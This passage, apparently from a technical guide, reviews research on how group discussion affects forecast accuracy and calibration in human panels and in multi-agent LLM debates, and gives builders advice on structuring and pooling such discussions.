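This comparison explains part of the conflict with the tournament. Mellers and colleagues compared the scores of individual team members with those of individuals working alone. A team member can improve just by moving toward teammates' forecasts, and a builder who averages independent forecasts gets that improvement without any discussion. Minson and Mueller used a harder test, comparing the discussed answer with an average of undiscussed ones. If a panel's judgments will be pooled anyway, discussion is worth adding only if it beats that average.

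### Facts that only one member holds

When forecasters discuss their reasons, they can in principle bring out facts that only one of them knows, which no pooling rule can do. Suppose three forecasters start from even odds on an event. They all know the same fact, which multiplies the odds by four, and each also knows a different fact, unknown to the others, that halves the odds. Each forecaster arrives at odds of 2 to 1 and says 67%. Someone who knew all four facts would divide 4 by 8 and get odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. Pooling the three forecasts still gives 67%, and extremizing moves the result further in the wrong direction.

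Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Mellers and colleagues cite research going back to Stasser and Titus in 1985, which found that groups tend to neglect information that only one member has. If our three forecasters spend the discussion on the fact they all know, each hears it twice more and may leave surer of "yes" than before. They will have missed the chance to correct the forecast, and their error will look like a consensus.

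Asking teammates questions seems to help. Minson et al. (2011) ran four studies in which pairs estimated quantities. People gave their partner's estimate too little weight, especially when it was far from their own. They moved closer to it, and became more accurate, when they asked about its basis than when they explained their own estimate, which fits the idea that explaining a view entrenches it. Discussing estimates also improved accuracy more than only exchanging them, which was still better than working alone.

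### Whether the confident members are the accurate ones

Groups tend to follow whoever seems most confident, and whether that helps depends on the question. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) took people who had answered perceptual questions alone, matched them in imaginary pairs, and used the more confident partner's answer. This reproduced the finding that two heads are better than one, without any conversation. But Koriat also found that confidence rises with the number of people who would give the same answer. The more confident partner is therefore usually right when most people are right about a question, but when most people are wrong, following that partner gives a worse result than even the weaker member of the pair gets.

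Koriat (2015) then had real pairs discuss their answers on a perceptual task and a general-knowledge task. Compared with following the more confident partner, discussion made pairs even more accurate on questions that most people get right and even less accurate on questions that most people get wrong. Averaging over a mixed set of questions could hide both effects.

*Wise teamwork* (Silver, Mellers and Tetlock, 2021) tested whether the match between confidence and knowledge within a group predicts how useful its discussion will be. The study covered 969 face-to-face discussions by 211 teams, on questions ranging from historical dates to stock prices. Each person privately entered an estimate and a confidence rating, talked with the group for two or three minutes, and then privately entered a new estimate. The group didn't have to agree. The researchers compared the average estimates before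 and after discussion to see whether discussion improved on simply averaging the initial estimates.

Silver told Knowledge at Wharton that about 90% of the time, groups became more confident after discussion, but their answers improved only about 55% or 60% of the time. Participants almost always believed the discussion had helped. Each of them had written down a private estimate first, so that step doesn't stop confidence from rising.

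Groups were more likely to improve when their more accurate members had been more confident before discussion. Silver and colleagues call this "collective confidence calibration", but it differs from calibration as used here. A group whose members are all 20 points too confident can still score perfectly, as long as the best-informed members are the most confident. The measure is closer to discrimination, applied to people instead of events. It predicted improvement even after the researchers allowed for how much the group knew at the start. However, the researchers only observed members' confidence and didn't change it, so the study doesn't show that correcting it would improve a group.

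Mellers and Silver suggested that group members think of at least one reason they might be wrong, hear an estimate and the reasons for it from every member, and change their own estimates only if they trust the reasons for doing so. They were still testing these suggestions at the time of the interview.

### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers who collect expert judgments have tried to let experts exchange information while limiting social pressure. In the Delphi method, participants first give their estimates privately, usually anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind them. Participants revise their estimates in private, and after two or more rounds the coordinator takes the mean or median. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful person to dominate, and participants don't need to agree because the coordinator combines their final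 estimates.

In one condition of the Good Judgment Project, people saw the distribution of others' forecasts, which resembles a Delphi exercise without reasons. Averaged over the three kinds of training in the first year, last-week Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.30 for people working alone, 0.27 for people who saw the distribution, and 0.22 for team members. Exchanging reasons probably accounts for some of the difference between the last two groups, but the teams had also received instruction in how to work together.

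The IDEA protocol is a version of Delphi with a real discussion in the middle. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The repliCATS project's *Resources for repliCATS participants* describes how the project uses it to judge research papers, and each step deals with a different problem:

1. **Investigate.** Each person reads the paper and privately gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest one and a best estimate, along with reasons. This prevents the loss of independence that hurt Minson and Mueller's pairs. Thinking about both ends of the range may also discourage false precision.
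2. **Discuss.** The group sees everyone's estimates and reasons, then comments on them. A fact that only one person knows is now in front of the others, whether or not that person would have spoken up.
3. **Estimate.** Each person revises in private, so nobody has to give in to the group or defend an earlier answer in public.
4. **Aggregate.** The organizers pool the second-round estimates with a formula. The most confident member can still persuade people, but can't speak for the group.

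None of these steps directly addresses the confidence that people gain from explaining themselves. Under the protocol, people write down their reasons at the start, which could make them surer of their first answer if Heath and Gonzalez are right.

### What repliCATS found

The repliCATS project asked groups to forecast whether published social science findings would replicate, meaning that other researchers would find the same effect in new data. Its results show how accurate IDEA groups can be, but are less informative about what discussion adds.

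In the pilot, described in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, five groups of five people judged 25 claims. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* reports that the process classified 84% of claims correctly in validation, with an AUROC of 0.94. These figures are probably too high. Wilkinson and Gould (2026), who describe the project's pooling software in *Introducing {aggreCAT}*, note that the pilot included some infamous replication failures and that many participants probably already knew the outcomes.

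*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) reports a cleaner test, using claims from early preprints that other teams had not yet tried to replicate. It compared experienced reviewers with beginners on 29 claims, of which 19 later replicated. After discussion, the experienced participants classified 61% correctly and the beginners 69%. Predicting that every claim would replicate would have got 66% right. Forecasts correlated weakly with outcomes in both groups, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

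Yet the average forecasts were close to the actual replication rate of 65.5%. The experienced participants' average probability was 64.7% before discussion and 64.8% after it, while the beginners' rose from 66.8% to 69.1%, slightly further from the actual rate. The beginners also changed both their estimates and their confidence significantly more than the experienced participants did. Discussion therefore did little harm to the overall level of confidence, but an average near the base rate doesn't establish that forecasts of 40% or 90% were calibrated.

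Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives results from the whole programme. RepliCATS predicted 76% of replication outcomes correctly, which is far better than guessing, since only about half of the papers tested replicated. Replication Markets, a separate project, reached 78% with surveys and betting markets instead of structured discussion. Each figure comes from the measure on which that method scored best. Groups can evidently forecast replications well after an IDEA discussion, but a separate project was about as accurate without one.

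Another way to protect independence is to let several small groups talk separately and then average their answers. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an experiment at a live event in which groups of five discussed estimation questions for one minute and agreed on an answer. The average of four group answers, from twenty people in total, was more accurate than the average of 1,400 individual ones. This is the opposite of what Minson and Mueller found with pairs. Consensus within a small group can therefore be harmless, or even useful, when other groups work independently. The result concerns accuracy, so we can't infer from it whether the groups knew how accurate they were.

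How a group talks may also matter. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* reports three studies in which groups that broke a problem into parts and estimated each part together tended to deliberate better. Estimating the parts gives members something to check besides how confident the others are.

### When teams kept their calibration

The Good Judgment Project's teams had several advantages over a typical laboratory group, the most important probably being access to new information. Questions stayed open for months, and members could look things up and share what they found. Silver and colleagues, by contrast, took away their participants' phones and gave them a few minutes. When a group can't get new information, only what its members already know can justify a rise in confidence.

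In the tournament, confidence and accuracy rose together as events unfolded. Moore and colleagues report average confidence of 59.0% and accuracy of 57.0% in the first month, and 76.4% and 76.1% in the last month of the third year, although the questions had changed by then. But forecasters who were certain early were overconfident. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the final fifth.

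The project also never required teammates to agree. Members talked only through a website, and each kept a separate forecast that they could change at any time. The organizers told them to give reasons, look for good evidence and challenge forecasts they disagreed with. A member who skipped a question received the median score of the teammates who answered it, so members gained by helping one another. In the third year, the organizers replaced the rankings of members within each team with rankings of whole teams, because they worried that the individual rankings encouraged rivalry.

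Seeing their Brier scores throughout the year may also have helped the forecasters. But rewards and feedback are not enough by themselves. Minson and Mueller's pairs lost money for every point of error and still ignored good advice. In one of Minson et al.'s studies, telling people how accurate they had been did not make them listen more to their partner or improve their estimates. The tournament's feedback may have worked better because it continued for months and came with instruction.

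Training is the only one of these conditions whose effect on overconfidence the project isolated. It gave its teams all the others together, so we can't tell which of them the good calibration depended on. Anyone modeling a multi-agent system on these teams would be wise to copy all the conditions, starting with private forecasts and access to fresh evidence.

Even a well-run discussion improves accuracy only if the members' errors differ. Minson et al. asked long-term dance partners to estimate their own performance scores. Both partners tended to overestimate, and discussion did not make their estimates more accurate.

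## Why discussion among AI agents can raise confidence more than accuracy

The Good Judgment Project's teams had months to look for new evidence. AI agents usually discuss a question for two or three rounds, often with nothing new to read except one another's answers, which makes them more like the laboratory groups. Some rise in confidence is still justified when a peer's answer draws on evidence the agent didn't have. But confidence can keep rising after the agents have no new information left to exchange.

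### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the two agents from earlier, whose independent signals are each right 70% of the time, both give "yes" a probability of 0.70. After one exchange, each adds the other's log odds to its own and correctly reaches 0.845.

Now suppose the agents keep talking, and in every round each one again adds the other's stated log odds to its own. From the second exchange on, the number each agent hears already contains its own signal, so the agent counts that signal again and the log odds double each round.

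| Exchanges so far | Log odds | Stated probability | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.700 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1.69 | 0.845 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 3.39 | 0.967 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 6.78 | 0.999 | 1.05 |

The agents learn nothing after the first exchange, so "yes" is still right 84.5% of the time. The first exchange improves the log loss, but after two more it is much worse than if the agents had never spoken. If both agents had read the same article, even the first exchange would be a mistake. This example illustrates the error, but real models don't update by such a simple formula.

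Rational agents would stop at 0.845. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior must hold the same probability once their probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis described how two people would reach that agreement by taking turns stating their probabilities, each allowing for what the other has already heard. If they could have observed only finitely many things, they agree after finitely many steps. In the example, each agent can predict that the other will say 0.845 in the second exchange, so hearing it doesn't change either agent's probability.

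Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that rational agents can agree without using all their evidence. Suppose one agent sees the first of two coin tosses, the other sees the second, and each estimates the chance that the coins match. Both say 50%, and repeating their estimates won't change them. They would know the answer if they told each other what they saw.

To copy the rational agents, a language model would have to work out how much of a peer's view came from the model's own earlier message. Typical debate prompts don't include an instruction to do this. The prompt in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) presents the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice" in every round, even though by the second round that reasoning may reflect the receiving agent's own first answer.

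### Following the majority or a confident peer

Agents can also give up a correct answer because their peers disagree with it. Wynn and colleagues tested this with ten different groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each group answered questions with known answers, then revised its responses twice. The majority vote was less accurate after discussion than before it in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on MMLU (a broad exam-style benchmark), and in four on grade-school mathematics. The largest drop was from 40.0% to 28.0%, in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents on MMLU.

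Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and an agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of its peers shared it. Telling the agents they would earn a payoff only for correct answers didn't stop this. The study measured accuracy, not confidence, but conformity raises the majority's vote share whether or not the majority is right. If a 2–1 split becomes 3–0, the share goes from 67% to 100%.

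Stronger models are better at correcting an error that most of their group shares, but they still usually fail to do so. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested agents on logic puzzles in which they had to work out which characters were lying. Agents that began in a correct majority almost always stayed correct. When agents began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of its teams, in only 3.6%.

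A confident peer can have a similar effect. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) had two reasoning models, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, answer 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect and debate those on which they disagreed. Both models adopted the opponent's answer more often when the opponent stated higher confidence. But the models stated about as much confidence in their first answers when they were wrong as when they were right, so stated confidence was a poor guide to which model should change its answer. It's unclear whether the stated confidence itself caused the changes or whether confident agents also wrote better arguments. Wu and colleagues found that letting agents see one another's confidence had no statistically significant effect on accuracy.

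In Vamosi and Forkert's debates, the models' confidence rose almost regardless of what happened. A model that changed its answer was often more confident in the new answer than in the old one, and a model that defended its answer lost no confidence after the criticism. This may be partly because the first speaker was prompted to be confident.

### Arguing for an assigned side

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, in debates on six policy motions. Each agent defended an assigned side over three rounds and privately stated its chance of winning after each of its speeches. Each of the four setups had 60 debates, which produced 120 ratings per round.

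| Setup | After opening speech | After rebuttal | After closing speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| A model against its copy | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Against its copy, with ratings public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| Against its copy, told its chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

The two sides' stated chances of winning show overconfidence without anyone having to judge the debates. Exactly one side wins each debate, so if both sides were calibrated, their chances would sum to 100% on average. Across 60 debates, they instead summed to an average of 146% after the opening speeches and 167% after the closing ones. At least one side was therefore overconfident on average, and the excess grew as the debates went on.

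The argument holds for averages but not for every debate. Two calibrated agents with different private evidence can each give their own side a 70% chance of winning the same debate, as long as their chances sum to less than 100% in other debates. Prasad and Nguyen therefore go too far in calling it logically impossible for both sides to be above 75%, as they were at the end of 61.7% of the debates between different models. Still, private evidence can't explain much of this result, because the two sides had read almost the same transcript, and the averages rule it out as a full explanation.

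The timing of the ratings may explain part of the rise in confidence. Each agent gave its rating just after writing a speech and before reading its opponent's speech from the same round, so by its final rating it had seen three of its own speeches but only two of its opponent's. A rational debater would allow for the missing speech, but an agent that has just argued its case may not, much as people become surer of a view by explaining it. The agents were also rating their chance of winning a debate, not the probability that a claim was true. The study, though good evidence about agents told to argue a side, is therefore weaker evidence about agents told to find the right answer.

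The last row of the table suggests that the prompt matters a great deal. Telling the agents that their chance of winning was exactly 50% removed their excess confidence at the start of the debate and most of it at the end. No debate in that setup finished with both sides above 75%.

### Treating agreement as proof

Agreement among agents is much stronger evidence for an answer when they reach it separately than when they agree because they read one another's answers. An agent that treats the second kind of agreement as independent support will become too confident.

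In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues looked for premature consensus, which means settling on an answer or following the majority without checking it independently. They examined 3,211 multi-round discussions that ended in a wrong answer. The tasks included medicine, finance, coding and ethics, and the agents ran on open models ranging from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. A language model labelled the errors in each discussion, and its labels matched those of human annotators fairly closely. Premature consensus occurred in 1,913 of the discussions (59.6%). In 1,053 of the 3,211 discussions (32.8%), the agents agreed because others had agreed or took the consensus itself as evidence.

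The counts from Pitre and colleagues don't establish that early agreement caused discussions to fail. In a comparison limited to the six tasks without coding, they found premature consensus in 71% of failed discussions and 20% of successful ones. But the failures were labelled with the knowledge that they had failed, while the successes were labelled blind to the outcome. In a separate set of 304 discussions, all labelled blind, premature consensus appeared in 134 and was about as common in correct discussions as in incorrect ones. Agents evidently settle early on right answers too. This is a danger for calibration because early agreement on a right answer looks the same from inside the discussion as early agreement on a wrong one.

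Between the first and final rounds, the agents' average stated confidence rose by 5.5 points to 93.1% when the final answer was right, and by 10.5 points to 89.3% when it was wrong. Discussion therefore cut the difference in confidence between right and wrong cases from about 9 points to about 4, which made confidence less useful for spotting errors.

Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made it harder for an initially correct minority to prevail. The share of discussions in which such a minority prevailed fell from 7.9% to 2.5%, while the share in which the group overrode one rose from 11.4% to 17.7%.

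Agreement can also come from the prompt. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three recent models discuss 50 opinion questions that have no right answer, and varied the tone of the instructions from turn to turn. Agents reported strong agreement with the peer they were answering in 71% to 96% of replies when the instructions were friendly, depending on the group, and in 10% to 19% when they were hostile. Yet agents' first and last choices were the same in 92% to 97% of cases.

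Qian could also read the token probabilities of two of the models. The probability of the option an agent already held stayed close to 100%, even after a peer pushed back. One of the two, Qwen3.8-27B, did agree less strongly with its earlier reasoning after a peer's argument. Its most likely rating of its own earlier statement dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, but its conclusion did not change.

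This study can't measure overconfidence because its questions have no right answers. It does show that changing the prompt's tone can fill a transcript with agreement or dispute while the agents' answers stay the same. It also suggests that agents don't always conform. Those that drop correct answers on exam questions may barely change their answers on matters of opinion, although the studies used different models as well as different questions.

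### The martingale result

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that discussion improves accuracy. In its model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. In each round, the agent sees its peers' answers and adds one to the count for each answer it sees.

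Suppose five identical agents, each of which also sees its own last answer, choose between two answers. Each starts with three counts for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers in the first round are right, which brings the counts to six and four, or 60% again. In general, if the counts sum to S, the belief in the right answer is p, and an agent sees N answers, its expected belief after the round is

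(Sp + Np) / (S + N) = p

When identical agents discuss a question, an agent's belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. The belief shifts from question to question, but discussion doesn't tend to move it toward the truth, because identical agents draw their answers from the same belief. A peer's answer therefore gives an agent no new information about the question.

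In the same model, discussion makes the agents more confident on average, but no more accurate. If four of the five first answers are right, every agent's belief in the right answer rises to 70%. If only one is right, that belief falls to 40%, leaving 60% on the wrong answer. Averaged over all possible splits, belief in the right answer stays at 60%, but belief in whichever answer the agent favours rises to 61.9% after one round and 63.7% after two.

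Voting, by contrast, does improve accuracy. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority answer is right 68.3% of the time. If they vote after one round of discussion, the figure in this example falls to 66.7%, because the same first answers have influenced all of them.

Choi and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with the model. They ran five agents on seven benchmarks and compared a vote on the first answers with several forms of debate. The vote averaged 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8% with Qwen2.5-7B, and 72.4% and 69.9% with Llama-3.1-8B. Debate sometimes did more harm than the model can easily explain. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent scored 81.4%, a vote without debate scored 99%, and five agents scored 67% after five rounds of debate.

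The theorem depends on strong assumptions: the agents are identical, they respond to each other's answers but not to the reasons behind them, they give every peer the same weight, and they receive no new evidence. Each reply to the theorem drops at least one of these assumptions.

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) weight each answer by the agent's confidence instead of weighting all answers equally. If right answers come with more confidence, belief drifts toward the truth. In the example above, suppose right answers carry a weight of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.5. With three right answers and two wrong ones, belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 65.5%. If the weights are 0.93 and 0.89, about the final averages that Pitre and colleagues measured, it rises only to 60.5%. The weighting therefore helps only to the extent that agents are more confident when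 they are right. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents to state calibrated confidence and to take account of their peers' confidence. They also started each debate with a more varied set of answers, to make it more likely that the right one was included. They report better results than both ordinary debate and majority voting on six question-answering benchmarks.

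### Problems where agents can check the reasons

A peer's argument can give an agent evidence that a vote alone would not. For example, if the peer points out that two steps in a solution contradict each other, the agent can check those steps. Discussion improves accuracy most on problems where agents can check arguments this way.

In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, the average agent solved 35.3% of four-character puzzles before the debate and 77.1% after it. With eight characters, the average rose from 22.7% to 44.9%. Some of the gain may come from longer thinking, because the debate took the characters one at a time, which made the agents reason in smaller steps, and the study didn't give a lone agent the same extra time. In Vamosi and Forkert's debates, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3. In 577 cases, a debate corrected a first speaker that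 had been more than 90% confident in a wrong answer. Much of the rise in confidence in these debates was probably justified, since the final answers were more accurate, but Vamosi and Forkert don't report how often answers at each level of confidence were right.

Even among Pitre and colleagues' agents, discussion corrected more errors than it introduced. Across the six tasks without coding, a wrong first-round majority led to a right final answer in 20.7% of discussions, while a right majority led to a wrong one in 3.6%. The exception was ethical judgment, where agents have little to check an argument against. On that task, discussion corrected errors in 3.3% of cases and introduced them in 12.3%. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, letting the agents retrieve evidence from documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while going from three agents to seven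 made no significant difference.

### Discussing event forecasts

An agent can't check a forecast the way it checks a proof, but its peers may have noticed a fact or a base rate that it missed. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this on 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, using GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three agents forecast each question separately, then each read all three forecasts and the reasons for them and forecast again. They compared the median forecast before and after discussion, which is the right test for a builder who would pool the forecasts even without discussion.

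Some panels had one agent from each model, and others had three copies of one model. Schneider and Schramm also prepared three pieces of background information for each question. They gave all three to every agent in some panels and a different one to each agent in the others.

| Panel | Log loss before | Log loss after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, shared information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
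| Three models, separate information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| One model, shared information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| One model, separate information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Discussion helped the mixed panels a little and didn't help the panels of copies, but the evidence for both findings is modest. With four comparisons, a cautious threshold for significance would be 0.0125, and none of the results meets it. The panels of copies with shared information got worse by as much as the mixed panels improved, but the change varied more between questions.

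Schneider and Schramm saw no consistent change in calibration when they compared calibration curves by eye. With only 202 questions, such curves are rough. A bin of 20 forecasts has a margin of error of around 20 points either way, so discussion could have made the forecasts moderately overconfident without anyone noticing. Their figures contain weak evidence of this. The spread of log loss between questions grew after discussion in all four kinds of panel, for example from 0.653 to 0.696 in the panels of copies with shared information. More extreme forecasts would have that effect, because they reduce log loss a little when right and increase it a lot when wrong, but other changes could produce it too.

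The study was also meant to test whether agents gain more from discussion when they have different information, but it couldn't. The background information, which a model had condensed from forecasters' comments, didn't significantly improve forecasts even for agents that received all of it, so the agents had little useful information to share.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) reports a more direct test. Its system, InfoDelphi, starts with up to 30 documents about a question. It gives all three agents the half that best match the question and divides the rest among them, so with 30 documents each agent reads 15 shared ones and five that no other agent sees. The agents forecast, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. On 375 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, the Brier score was 0.206 without discussion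 and 0.178 with it.

Part of that gain only makes up for the split, since without discussion each agent misses a third of the documents. The fairer comparison is with methods that hide no documents. InfoDelphi scored 12% to 18% better than the strongest single-agent and multi-agent alternatives, which puts their scores at about 0.20 to 0.22. Splitting the evidence without discussion was therefore no better than the best of these alternatives, and the advantage came from combining the split with discussion.

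In their main experiments, Li and colleagues ran all three agents on the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, and they report consistent improvements with other models, both open and proprietary. Schneider and Schramm's panels of copies gained nothing from discussion. The comparison suggests that copies can benefit when they have useful and different information to share, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

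Li and colleagues explain the gain with a model in which each agent's error has a public part, which all the agents share, and a private part. If the two parts are equally large, the errors have a correlation of 0.5, compared with 1 for agents that read all the same material. Three agents then count as 1.5 under the formula for the effective number of agents. The model assumes that the private errors are independent. This is optimistic when the documents are about a single event, because news stories often repeat one another.

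They also argue that exchanging numbers without reasons can only lose information, but this is too strong when agents hold different evidence. The two agents that moved correctly from 0.70 to 0.845 exchanged only numbers. Reasons matter more in cases like the two coins, where agents learn nothing from the numbers.

We can't tell from the results whether InfoDelphi's agents became overconfident, because Li and colleagues score it by Brier score and accuracy, and a gain in discrimination could hide a loss of calibration. InfoDelphi pools the final forecasts by averaging their log odds, giving more weight to forecasts further from 50%, so an agent that became too sure during the discussion would also gain influence over the result. For example, forecasts of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60 pool to 0.84, compared with 0.76 under equal weights.

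### Where overconfidence appears

The evidence for overconfidence is clearest when agents defend an assigned side. It is also good for questions with known answers, where agents tend to start out overconfident and then become more confident in the cases they get wrong. Problems with checkable steps are a partial exception, because accuracy rises as well. For event forecasts, none of these studies shows that discussion causes overconfidence, and none is precise enough to rule it out. Many models' initial forecasts are too cautious, so a discussion that raised a forecast from 60% to 70% for no good reason could improve their calibration, but it would make calibration worse if the agents started out calibrated.

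Panels made up of copies of the same model that have read the same material are most at risk of gaining more confidence than accuracy, because they share the most errors and have the least to learn from one another. Mixing models only partly protects against this. Wynn and colleagues' mixed groups often lost accuracy, especially when they included a weak model, and Huang and colleagues found that debate itself makes agents' errors more alike. Giving agents different evidence probably matters more than using different models, but the support for this comes largely from one study.

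Stated confidence or agreement is harder to interpret when prompts tell agents to win, be confident or seek common ground. Much of this evidence comes from models that were small or already old by late 2026, and stronger models seem to resist a wrong majority better. Newer models might therefore conform less, but when confidence rises in a round that brought no new evidence and no checkable argument, repetition may still be the cause.

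## Running a discussion and combining its rounds

A builder can limit these problems by fixing the steps of a discussion in advance. Delphi and IDEA, two methods for pooling human experts' judgments, offer an order that also suits AI agents. Each agent gives a private probability, the agents exchange what they know, each gives a new private probability, and a formula combines the results.

### Record first-round probabilities in private

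Each agent should research the question, write out its reasoning and state a probability before seeing anything from another agent. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) reports that models did better when they wrote the reasoning before the answer. An agent forecasting an event gives the probability of that event, but on a question with several possible answers it should give a probability for each one, so that its numbers stay comparable if it changes its answer.

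The builder should keep the agents' first-round probabilities, because a discussion can lose a right answer that one agent had at the start. When Lin and Hooi had GPT-4o-mini debate Phi-4 and only one model began with the right answer, the two converged on it less than half the time. The builder can also pool the first-round probabilities to get a baseline that the discussion has to beat.

### Decide whether to hold a discussion

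The number of messages to read grows quickly as agents are added to a discussion. If every agent reads every other agent's latest message, two agents read two messages per round in total, and ten agents read 90.

Some of the apparent gain from discussion comes from agents reconsidering their answers, which they can also do alone. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) separates the two effects by having some agents correct their own work in isolation over several rounds. On hard arithmetic problems, copies of the small model Ministral-3-8B scored 48.3% when they worked in isolation. Copies that debated scored 20.7%, below the 24.7% of a single unrevised answer, and used more than twice as many tokens as the isolated copies. This was debate's worst result in the study, but isolated correction also matched or beat debate for all three models tested on hard exam questions. A builder who tests discussion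 should therefore also test letting agents revise their answers alone.

A popular compromise is to hold a discussion only when the first answers differ. Elahi and colleagues used pairs of small open models to compare this with debating every question. The table shows how F1, an accuracy measure that accounts for each answer category, changed relative to the better agent working alone.

| Benchmark | Debate on every question | Debate only on disagreement |
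|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | −4.8 points | −0.2 |
| VAST (an author's stance on a topic) | −6.0 | −2.2 |
| EZStance (an author's stance on a topic) | −8.2 | −0.6 |
| HatEval (hate speech) | −3.3 | +4.8 |
| MMLU (college exam questions) | +4.4 | +3.1 |

Debating only when the agents disagreed did better than full debate on four of the five benchmarks, presumably because it preserved many correct answers the agents already agreed on. It can't correct an error that both agents make, which may be why full debate did better on MMLU. A builder can find out which effect is larger by having the agents discuss a random sample of the questions they agree on, then counting how many answers change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

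Other methods decide from a single agent's answer whether a debate is needed. *iMAD* (2025) trains a classifier to detect signs of hesitation in the answer. On medical exam questions, it reached the highest accuracy of the methods compared and used 68% fewer tokens than full debate. On MMLU, it did slightly worse than full debate because wrong answers were often worded fluently and confidently. DOWN, a simpler method that triggers debate based on the agent's confidence, barely outperformed a single agent on one benchmark. Both methods tend to miss confident errors, which hurt calibration most.

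*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) proves, under some assumptions, that debating only uncertain questions takes less computation than debating all of them and is more accurate on average than keeping the leading agent's answer. The theorem doesn't guarantee that it is as accurate as debating every question.

Agents seldom give exactly the same number when forecasting an event, so the builder needs a threshold for what counts as disagreement. A gap of 1 in log odds, such as between 50% and 73% or between 90% and 96%, is a reasonable starting point. Neither Schneider and Schramm nor Li and colleagues, who built InfoDelphi, tested such a threshold. Their results suggest that discussing a forecast is most likely to help when the agents use different models or hold different evidence. The model's ability may matter too. In repeated runs of InfoDelphi,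 discussion improved DeepSeek-V3.2's Brier score from 0.184 to 0.163, but the weaker Llama 4 Scout's only from 0.209 to 0.204.

### Choose what the agents may see

Agents can exchange evidence, reasons, answers and confidence. The case for exchanging reasons is fairly good. InfoDelphi's Brier score was 0.206 without discussion, 0.211 when agents saw only each other's forecasts, and 0.178 when they also saw each other's reasons.

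Li and colleagues also tried giving every agent all the documents, which scored 0.193, worse than the standard version's 0.178. But when they ran the standard version three more times with the same model, it averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009. Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the standard version's lead over the version without reasons, but it may explain the lead over the version with shared documents. The comparison is therefore weaker support for splitting the evidence than the original scores suggest.

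It is less clear whether agents should see one another's confidence. Lin and Hooi tested this with a system called ConfMAD, in which GPT-4o-mini debated either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4 on questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics, reasoning and exam subjects. The agents first answered privately, then took turns for two rounds, and each message included a confidence score from 0 to 100. In some versions, Lin and Hooi first calibrated the scores with Platt scaling, using separate questions. The table shows their results averaged over both pairs of models and all four benchmarks.

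| Confidence that agents see | Accuracy | ECE of final answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | not applicable |
| Stated, raw | 75.1% | 0.23 |
| Stated, calibrated | 76.3% | 0.10 |
| Token probability, raw | 74.4% | 0.27 |
| Token probability, calibrated | 76.0% | 0.03 |

The version without confidence settled disagreements at random, while the others took the more confident agent's answer. This difference explains little of the gain, because the individual agents' final answers also improved, by about 3 points on average with calibrated stated confidence. Calibration itself added 1 to 2 points of accuracy and improved ECE much more.

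An agent that defers to whichever side has the higher raw confidence score can do worse than a coin flip. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 still disagreed on some questions after a round of debate. Among those where one of them was right and their raw token probabilities differed, the right agent was more confident in only 27 of 99 cases. With calibrated scores, it was more confident in 100 of 174.

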